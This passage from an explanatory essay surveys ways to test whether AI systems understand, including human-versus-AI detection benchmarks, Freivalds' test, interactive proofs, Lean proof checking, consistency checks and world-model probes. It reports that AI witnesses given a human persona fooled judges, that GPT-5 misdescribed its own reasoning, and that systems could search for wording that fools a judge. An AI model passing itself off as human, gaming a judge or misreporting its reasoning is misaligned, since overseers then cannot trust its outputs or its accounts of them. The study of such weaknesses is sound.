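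Newer models do much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of transcripts from five-minute games in which an interrogator talked to a person and an AI side by side. The judge reads both conversations and says which witness was the person, so guessing scores 50%. The human interrogators were right in 54.6% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, even though neither could ask questions.

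The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that was right 89.4% of the time when it received only the witnesses' words. Detectors of this kind estimate how likely a language model would be to write each word, given the words before it. If the text is very predictable, a model probably wrote it. The detector doesn't need to follow the conversation to make this estimate. However, DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also relies on word probabilities, did no better than guessing.

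GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59% on ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Anyone who follows the conversation can easily recognise ELIZA, but it doesn't write like a language model. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

The language models had a different weakness. Some AI witnesses had instructions to play an introverted, laid-back college student who was into internet culture. The instructions made them far harder to recognise, both for the language models and for people:

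| Judge | AI witness without a persona | AI witness with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The persona affected the witness's tone and choice of subjects, but apparently not the statistical patterns that GPTZero relies on.

GPTZero's 89.4% isn't a pass by Watt's standard, because he wanted a judge that matches people and GPTZero is too accurate. Opus 4.6 is also too accurate, but its errors follow a more human pattern. It sees through ELIZA and is fooled by the student persona, as people tend to be, whereas GPTZero does the reverse. This pattern may not be a sign that Opus 4.6 has something like naive psychology, since Hager and colleagues point out that a task a statistical detector can do so well may not measure an ability to think about minds. They also trained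 DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled transcripts, and it got 78.5% right, about the same as Opus 4.6.

The best judges, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, may also have had an advantage because they are newer than the AI witnesses, which were ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and a version of Meta's Llama. They may have seen text from those witnesses during training and learned to recognize it. GPT-4, which had no such opportunity, scored 48.3%, but it is a weaker model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advantage mattered. A fairer test would use witnesses released after the judges.

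### Telling correct answers apart

In all of these experiments, a judge may recognise a machine by its mistakes rather than its style. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) ruled out mistakes as a clue by using only answers that had earned full marks. People and GPT-4 had answered questions about what characters were thinking or doing in eight short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers paired each machine answer with a human one and asked judges to find either the machine's answer or the person's. They later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.

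More than 3,800 people each judged one pair, and the models made the same number of judgements. Zhao and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and negative for one that is systematically wrong. With only four judgements of each pair in each order, the highest possible sensitivity was about 2.6.

| Judge | Answers compared | Task: find the machine's answer | Task: find the person's answer |
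|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4's and people's | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's and people's | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5's and people's | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5's and people's | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's, and GPT-5 was also a much better judge. The negative figure for GPT-4 fits the reversed verdicts that Rathi and colleagues found. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks. Because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, this tendency helped it find the machine's answer but hurt when it had to find the person's.

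The clues were mostly superficial. A simple statistical model that used twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could identify the source of 98% of the answers in the GPT-4 experiment and 93% in the GPT-5 experiment. GPT-5 punctuated more densely than people and made fewer typing errors, and it relied on both differences when judging. Human judges still gave weight to length, although it no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones.

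GPT-5 was also judging its own writing, the kind of pairing Watt wanted to exclude. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 had the same advantage and did badly. But the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-5 would recognise another company's model.

GPT-5 could not accurately explain its decisions either. It usually named features that did influence its choices, but it sometimes got their effect backwards. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of a machine, although it tended to judge more detailed answers to be human. Such explanations could easily mislead an examiner who reads them to check whether a judge used understanding.

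### Why being different isn't a lack of understanding

All the answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were correct, so none gave evidence of a lack of understanding. GPT-5 could still tell most of the machine's answers from the human ones by their punctuation. An examiner who took "written by a machine" to mean "written without understanding" would have wrongly failed every answer that GPT-5 correctly identified as the machine's.

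The persona results show the opposite danger. Telling a model to sound like a laid-back student doesn't teach it any physics. If it had the misconception that ice floats in every liquid, the instruction presumably wouldn't correct it. But the instruction would make a judge such as Opus 4.6 much more likely to take the model for a person. An examiner who took human-sounding answers as a sign of understanding would miss the misconception.

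French's profile has both problems. A being with senses unlike ours might master physics and still fail because it gave strange answers about the smell of bread. A program with a stolen copy of the profile could pass without understanding anything, rather like Block's machine with its recorded conversations. French acknowledged the false alarms, but he assumed that no machine could copy the answers without living a human life.

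A record of human answers might be better evidence of understanding if it separated the answers of people who understand from those of people who don't. A physics teacher could collect explanations of floating from students who later passed a long and varied exam and from students who failed it. A program could then check which group's explanations a tested system's explanations resembled more. This would be a reasonable way to sort new students, because they are likely to make the same kinds of mistakes as earlier ones, but machines may make different ones. A weak student might never mention a lattice, while the language model in the ice example recited the textbook explanation perfectly before misapplying it, so the program would group its first answer with those of the students who passed.

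## Checks that take less ability than the task

For some questions, a program can check a new answer directly, with far less work than answering takes. This helps when nobody has answered the question before, because an answer key or a record of past answers is then no use. In parts of mathematics, it is provably possible to tell whether an answer is right without knowing the subject. Plato assumed the opposite about medicine, that nobody can tell whether a treatment is right without medical knowledge.

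### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers often multiply large matrices, for instance when running a language model. Each entry in the product AB is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the corresponding numbers in a column of B and adding the results. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the tested system returns C, with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13).

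In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to catch such errors without working out AB. The judge picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If it picks r = (1, 1), the test goes as follows:

1. Multiplying B by r gives (2, 4).
2. Multiplying A by that result gives (1×2 + 2×4, 3×2 + 4×4), or (10, 22).
3. Multiplying C by r gives (4 + 6, 10 + 13), or (10, 23).
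4. The second numbers differ, so C is wrong.

A correct C always passes, but an incorrect one can pass too. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10), because the zero cancels the column that contains the error. The test detects this error with two of the four possible lists, the ones that end in 1.

To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, a judge can compare A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random list of 0s and 1s. If C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists expose the mistake. Suppose there is a wrong entry in column 5. Changing the fifth number in r from 0 to 1, while keeping the others the same, changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that entry's row by exactly the size of the error. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two lists exposes the mistake. After 20 rounds with fresh lists, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most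 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million. The lists must be unpredictable, because a system that knew them in advance could put its errors where the zeros would hide them.

Each round takes about 3n² multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns, compared with n³ for the method taught in schools. When n is 10,000, 20 rounds of checking take about 170 times less work than multiplying by the school method. Faster methods exist, and many researchers expected the best possible one to need only about n² steps, which would leave checking with almost no advantage. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that, it claims, shows multiplying takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Even if the proof is correct, checking has only a small advantage over the best possible method at ordinary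 sizes, because n^0.25 is only 10 when n is 10,000. Its advantage over the methods people use in practice is much larger.

A judge that can run Freivalds' test could also multiply the matrices itself, given enough time. It lacks speed rather than knowledge, so this example alone doesn't refute Plato.

### Program checkers

Manuel Blum, later one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, and Sampath Kannan extended the idea to other tasks in 1989. No general method can decide whether a program is correct on every input. According to Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, Blum and Kannan therefore asked for less: a checker that decides whether an untrusted program P is right about one particular input. The checker may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

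- if P is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer with a probability of at least 2/3;
- if P's answer on this input is wrong, the checker accepts it with a probability below 1/3.

Repeating the check enough times and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error arbitrarily rare. If the program P is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject, so a pass certifies only P's answer on this input.

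Their best-known checker deals with graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. Suppose graph G is the chain 1–2–3–4 and graph H is the chain 2–4–1–3. They are isomorphic, which is easy to see with four dots but can be very hard to see with a thousand. Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* explains how the checker handles each answer P might give.

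If P answers "yes", the checker makes P find the matching:

1. It marks dot 1 in G by attaching a small, distinctive cluster of extra dots.
2. It attaches the same cluster to each dot of H in turn, and asks P each time whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. A correct P says no for dot 1 of H, which is in the middle of its chain, and yes for dot 2, which is at an end.
3. It repeats this for the other dots of G with different clusters, until it has matched 1, 2, 3 and 4 in G with 2, 4, 1 and 3 in H.
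4. It confirms that every line in G corresponds to a line in H. If the matching fails, or if P finds no partner for some dot, P has contradicted itself.

If P answers "no", there is no matching to inspect, and the checker uses chance instead:

1. It secretly picks G or H at random and shuffles the numbers on the dots.
2. It asks P whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G.
3. If P's "no" was right, a correct P says yes exactly when the checker picked G.
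4. If P's "no" was wrong, as it would be here, a shuffled chain looks the same whichever graph it came from. P can only guess, and it is right half the time.

After 100 repetitions, the chance that a false "no" goes undetected is 1 in 2^100. For graphs with 1,000 dots, the checker needs at most about 500,000 questions to test a "yes", whereas the number of possible matchings has 2,568 digits. The checker only marks, shuffles and compares, without looking inside P or having its own method for deciding whether two graphs match.

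The person who designs such a check supplies the ingenuity behind it. In *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004) warn that writing a checker for most problems takes considerable knowledge of the subject and is easy to get wrong. They examined several checkers from a commercial software library and found a logical error in one meant to check calculations of the maximum flow through a network.

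### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power (the verifier) questions a system (the prover) that may be far more powerful and may be lying. Arora and Barak illustrate this with Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup, tossing a coin to decide which goes on the left. She then tastes both and tells him which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, he can believe her, because someone guessing would do that less than once in 10^15 attempts.

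Arthur doesn't need to be able to taste any difference. He knows the right answer because he poured the drinks, just as a CAPTCHA program has the word stored because it drew the picture. This is a better counterexample to Plato than Freivalds' test, since the judge may lack the tested ability altogether. But the result shows only that Marla can tell the cups apart. If Arthur always filled the Pepsi cup higher, she might be telling them apart by sight rather than taste.

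An interactive proof must be complete and sound. It is complete if a prover with a true claim can convince the verifier with high probability. It is sound if a prover with a false claim will probably fail, whatever strategy it uses. Completeness therefore limits false alarms, and soundness limits misses. Soundness differs from the accuracy of an LLM judge because it covers every strategy the prover could use. A judge that misses 1% of wrong answers in an experiment may miss far more when a system searches for wording that fools it.

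A limited verifier can check surprisingly hard claims by combining questioning with randomness. Without randomness, it can be convinced only of claims that also have a short written proof. Researchers proved in 1990 that a verifier that tosses coins can be convinced of anything that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could work out, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. Such claims include which player can force a win in certain board games.

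The main trick in the proof can be shown with a lamp that has two switches. The lamp is on if at least one switch is on, so it is on in three of the four settings. If x and y stand for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off, then x + y − xy equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Its values over the four settings add up to 3. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the total is 4.

1. The verifier asks for a formula that gives, for each x, the total over both positions of y. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
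2. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it lies again and sends 2x + 1.
3. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, for example 7, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 15.
4. The verifier works out the original formula for x = 7 with y = 0 and with y = 1. It gets 7 and 1, which add up to 8, and rejects the claim.

A switch can't be in position 7, but the formula still has a value there, and the verifier can use that value to detect a lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line escapes detection for at most one of the 101 numbers. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, far too many for the verifier to count. The prover does all the counting, and the verifier eliminates one switch per round, finishing in 100 rounds.

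A later paper, *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), shows that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate that it was carried out correctly. Such a certificate could prove that a particular language model produced the answer "ice floats in any liquid", but not that the answer is true. Debate between AI systems, in which two provers argue before a weaker judge, also draws on this theory.

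### Lean as a judge

Mathematicians don't need to question the prover if it writes out every step of its proof. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few basic assumptions.

In slides for a 2026 talk, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives a short example proof that twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to n equals n(n + 1). The proof first confirms this for n = 0, where both sides are 0. It then shows that if the theorem holds for one number, it holds for the next, because both sides grow by 2(n + 1). Lean's kernel checks both steps by rewriting symbols. This is close to what the man in Searle's Chinese room does, except that the kernel's rules fit in a small program.

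A machine that lacks understanding can check a proof more dependably than an expert. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged users of Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify one of his own theorems. He had spent much of the previous year obsessed with its proof and wrote, "I still have some small lingering doubts." Lean's users finished in 2022 and confirmed the theorem.

OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is a much larger case, with a 111-page paper and a Lean version of about 258,000 lines. On 5 December 2026, a website that rechecks mathematical results published *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*. The website had rebuilt the proof and run it through two kernels, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, so that a bug in one was unlikely to matter. Both accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three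 standard assumptions and never used "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a step they haven't yet proved.

A kernel checks the last line of a long proof as reliably as the first, which matters because AI systems now produce very long proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean code for that proof at 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second would take 201 days without sleep.

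### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For the matrix proof, the statement is in a short file, which Maier read. The file defines a program as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts one unit for each, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. Maier noticed that the paper's own theorem also allows division. The difference doesn't affect the exponent, because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, for most kinds of numbers, programs can avoid division with few extra operations. But Maier had to understand the subject to notice the difference and to know why it was harmless.

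A formal statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. The matrix paper implies that any circuit that detects repeated entries in a list must be larger than a certain size. OpenAI had left part of this argument in ordinary prose, so Go Check Yourself put that part into Lean. If a mistake in the definitions had meant that no circuit counted as detecting repeats, the theorem would have been true just as "every unicorn weighs a ton" is true because there are no unicorns, and the kernel would have accepted it. The auditors ruled this out by building a circuit for every length of list and proving that it detected repeats.

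Reading formal statements takes far less time than reading proofs. For ten results by an OpenAI model, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But someone still has to read the statements, and their number is growing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looks at 372 results that OpenAI released later, on 6 October. Lean certificates fully covered 42% of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

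### A correct output without understanding

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the result about repeated entries was the first of its kind, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed it in the matrix paper. Two outside readers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, pointed it out after publication. Lean had accepted the lemma behind the result along with thousands of routine ones, and nothing in its verdict marked that lemma as a breakthrough.

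Experts have also had the reverse experience of knowing that a proof is right without knowing why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI-written proof that starts from his own work. He presumes it is correct because of the Lean version, but he needs time to digest it and finds OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning opaque. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on the proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."

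When a program such as Lean checks a proof, people still have to supply the understanding. After an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers, four researchers worked through the proof and wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organised it around four main steps and proved a weaker version of the result to bring out the key ideas. Lean would accept either version, but its check doesn't show which is easier to learn from.

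A certificate is also poor evidence of whether whoever produced the proof understood it. A student who memorised a proof symbol by symbol will pass the check, while one who found a good argument but got a sign wrong will fail, as will someone who wrote nonsense. In October OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of them checked in Lean, after someone found a sign error. Withdrawing them was right, but a sign error is weak evidence that their author lacked understanding.

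A system can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. On the ability-based definition, if a system keeps proving new theorems in many areas of mathematics, that is strong evidence that it understands mathematics. A kernel with no such understanding can check the proofs, and it doesn't need an answer key. This may be the best example of a judge testing for understanding it lacks.

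However, the successes have to be weighed against the number of attempts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. Failing to solve a famous open problem doesn't count against a system, but a developer can let the system try each problem many times and keep only the proofs Lean accepts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. Blind guessing would never produce a proof of 258,000 lines, so the system must have considerable ability. But Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition also limits how often a system may give ridiculous answers, and a list of accepted proofs omits the rejected ones.

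### Which parts of the world can be checked

Most questions about the world are not theorems. Many still have a part that a simple program can check:

| Task | What a simple program can check | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of names | The names are in order and none is missing or new | Whether the user wanted them sorted by surname |
| Plan a train journey | Each train runs and each connection leaves enough time | Whether the traveller can manage the stairs with a pram |
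| Design a bridge | The forces balance in the equations | Whether the equations describe the real ground under it |
| Say what a lease requires | The quoted clause appears in the lease | Whether the clause applies to this tenant |

The left-out parts all depend on fitting a precise description to an untidy situation, and skill at this is much of what people mean by understanding the world. Extracting meaning from a text is even harder to check, because hardly any of it reduces to a rule.

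Floating and sinking seem well suited to formal checks. A developer could give Lean the rule that a solid object floats in a liquid if and only if it is less dense than the liquid, and otherwise sinks. The developer could then add the densities of ice (0.92 grams per cubic centimetre) and pure alcohol (0.79) and ask the tested system to prove that ice sinks in alcohol. Lean would reject any attempt to prove from these premises that ice floats in alcohol. The developer could generate thousands of such problems with other solids and liquids, and Lean would mark them all without error.

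Suppose a system must say whether a steel ship floats, and must write the premises itself. It enters the densities of steel (7.8 g/cm³) and water (1.0 g/cm³) and proves that the ship sinks. Every step follows from the premises, so the proof checker Lean accepts the proof. But the premises treat a hull full of air as a solid block of steel, and the judge has to know something about ships to notice the mistake.

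## Testing whether a system's answers fit together

A judge that has no information about ships will accept the system's proof that a steel ship sinks. But if the judge also prompts the system with "Do steel ships float?" and gets the answer yes, it can detect that the two answers contradict each other. It doesn't need a reference answer or a way to check either answer separately, though it still can't determine which one is right.

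### How a consistency test works

In a consistency test, the judge changes a question, and the test's designer already knows how that change should affect the answer. Suppose the judge doesn't know how much of a floating ice cube shows above the water.

1. It asks what percentage of a 2-centimetre cube is above the surface. The system answers 8%.
2. It doubles the width of the cube and changes nothing else. The designer knows that this makes no difference to the percentage.
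3. It asks the new question in a separate conversation, so that the system can't see its first answer. The system answers 16%.
4. It compares the two answers. They differ, so at least one is wrong.

The first answer was right, but the judge cannot verify that. If the system had answered 30% both times, it would have passed.

A consistency test can show that a system makes many errors, but not that it makes few. Suppose a system answers 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions and contradicts itself on 20 pairs. At least 20 of its 200 answers must be wrong. The other 80 pairs could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

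Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, designed such tests for systems that may be better than anyone who could mark their answers. Their general rule is that if questions are related in a way P, their correct answers must be related in a way Q. The judge only has to recognise P and Q. For the ice cubes, P is "these differ only in size" and Q is "these percentages are equal".

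Consistency tests have been run on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Leela evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and in a test of 200,000 such positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In another position, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Even an amateur who could never beat Leela can see that something is wrong with those estimates.

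The checker for graph isomorphism also looks for contradictions, but its designers proved that a wrong answer will probably produce one. Nobody has a similar proof for chess positions or for forecasts, which Fluri and colleagues tested next. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about future events and scored each contradiction from 0 to 1, counting scores above 0.2 as strong:

| Rule | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5 | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
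|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Some quantities can only rise or only fall, such as the record time for 100 metres | 42% | 16% |
| The chances of two events fit the chance of each given the other | 69% | 59% |

For the first rule, a strong contradiction means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Under the last rule, Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A).

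These models are old, and GPT-4 was already more consistent than GPT-3.5. But a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the world. A program that answered "50%" to every question about probability would obey the first, second and fourth rules. A system can also improve on one rule while getting worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions of the first rule fell from 11% to 3%, but those of the second rose from 13% to 17%.

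### Defining a concept and failing to use it

The tested system in the ice example stated a principle correctly and then didn't apply it, which is a different kind of contradiction. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models do this. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that it didn't.

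They start from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get both the definition and the examples wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore ask a few good questions and infer the rest.

In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they hold f*. A system has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

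Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined these concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The correct verdicts came from the researchers, from experts and from purpose-built scripts, so a judge that didn't know the concepts could not have run this version of the test.

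The researchers also devised two automated versions, in which the model judges its own answers. In the first, the model writes either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and then, in a separate conversation, classifies that text as an example or not.

The second version begins with a question from a standard exam that the model has answered correctly:

1. The model writes five more questions about the same concept.
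2. It answers each one.
3. It also writes a copy of each answer with a subtle mistake added.
4. In separate conversations, it grades the answers and the spoiled copies.

If it fails one of its own answers or passes a spoiled copy, something has gone wrong, and no person has to know the correct answer. This table gives the share of responses that were wrong or inconsistent. The first three columns cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

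| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Contradicted its own example | Misgraded its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
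| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% | 41% |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2% | 33% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the published rates for classifying and for both automated versions so that guessing would score 1. The overall rate of 0.55 for classifying therefore means that the models got about 28% of the examples wrong. A LessWrong blog post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. The doubling does make them easy to misread.

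The post also objects that people, like models, show a gap between knowing a concept and applying it, even if theirs is smaller. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people. Some of the tasks look hard. For example, one is to construct a game with three choices for each player, all payoffs different, and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Someone who understands Pareto optimality might well get this wrong at the first attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every task of producing an example in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those about psychological biases.

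Definitions may also be too easy a keystone, since models have read so many of them. Mancoridis and colleagues tried stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that models which passed these did only slightly better on further examples. So the gap doesn't come only from relying on definitions. But *Understanding Large Language Models* objects more generally that failing particular tasks which people pass doesn't show that a system lacks the ability altogether, because thought isn't something a system either has or lacks.

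Mancoridis and colleagues call the misgrading rate a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model gives a wrong answer and then marks it correct, the procedure records no error. The judge and the tested system are the same model, so they share the same blind spots. Self-grading can therefore find only the mistakes that a model makes inconsistently. It may also count cases that aren't misunderstandings, for example when the "subtle mistake" is too slight to make the answer wrong.

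All of these models are old, and the newer reasoning models in the table, o1-mini and o3-mini, contradicted their own examples much less often than GPT-4o did. But more recent models still have trouble with definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models judged definitions that researchers had made false, for instance by leaving out an essential part. All the models missed the problem in 69 of these definitions. In another 78 cases, the two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected.

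One such definition was of demand paging, in which a computer loads data into memory only when a program needs it. The definition left out the condition that the program must need the data. Opus 4.6 supplied this condition in its reasoning, then accepted the definition instead of marking the omission as an error. A judge that does this will pass a system whose definition lacks the part that would show understanding.

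### Good directions from an incoherent map

A system can answer individual questions correctly even when no single picture of the world fits all its answers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found this in models trained to give directions in Manhattan. They turned records of taxi rides into routes such as "east, north, north" and trained models to predict the next step, without ever showing them a map. On new trips, the models' routes were valid at least 96% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

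Checking whether each next step is legal can be misleading. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, and keeps no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations from different starting points. They use the word "state" for everything that determines which steps may come next. For a taxi this is the current corner and the destination. Two rules follow:

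- If two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- If two routes lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one but not the other, and the model should find it.

They applied the tests to models trained on three kinds of route. The second kind used shortest routes with the street lengths varied at random, to imitate traffic, and the third used random wandering:

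| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Differences between states found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The first model's routes averaged about 38 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect roughly a third of the routes. Its success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that it hardly ever recovered from a detour.

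The researchers also drew the map that each model's directions implied, keeping real streets wherever they could. Even the map for the model trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

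But this model coped very well with detours, still producing valid routes 74% of the time when each step had a 75% chance of a detour. So a system can fail the first test half the time and still navigate very well. The score also depends on a threshold, since the researchers counted a step as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as a weakness and avoids them with a method based on adversarial sequences.

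For the first test, the judge only has to know that two routes end at the same corner. A passenger could notice that without a map and without knowing which streets lead on from there. For the second, the judge needs the map because it has to know which continuations are really possible. Drawing the implied map also required the true positions of the corners. In practice, Vafa and colleagues used the real street network throughout, including to find pairs of routes that ended at the same corner.

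### What a system carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, extended the idea from a model's answers to how it learns. A model that has grasped how something works should use that knowledge when it learns a related task from a few examples. They call their test of this an inductive bias probe, because inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another.

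One experiment used the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model on 100 labelled examples. Because the labels were random, a new board had no correct label for the judge to know. But if the model had learned to rely on the board, it should have given the same label to two sequences that led to the same board.

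Scores on this test range from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). One common type of model scored 0.71 without any training on Othello and 0.70 after training on 20 million games. But the same training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when it had to learn which player had more pieces on the board, so it had learned a good deal about the board that the test didn't detect. Vafa and colleagues suggest that models tend to treat boards that allow the same next moves as the same, since predicting a move doesn't require telling them apart.

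In the best-known experiment in "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The program found a different, meaningless formula in each of five samples, and three of the formulas left out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

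This is good evidence that the model hadn't learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it didn't understand orbits. Kepler described the shapes of orbits before Newton explained them with a force, and he would have failed this test too. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to specify a world model in advance. If a system has learned a different but workable model, the test will show only that it lacks the specified one.

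They also ran a small trial with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the other 440 force values. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model that could use Newton's law could still have failed to apply it.

### Humanity's First Exam

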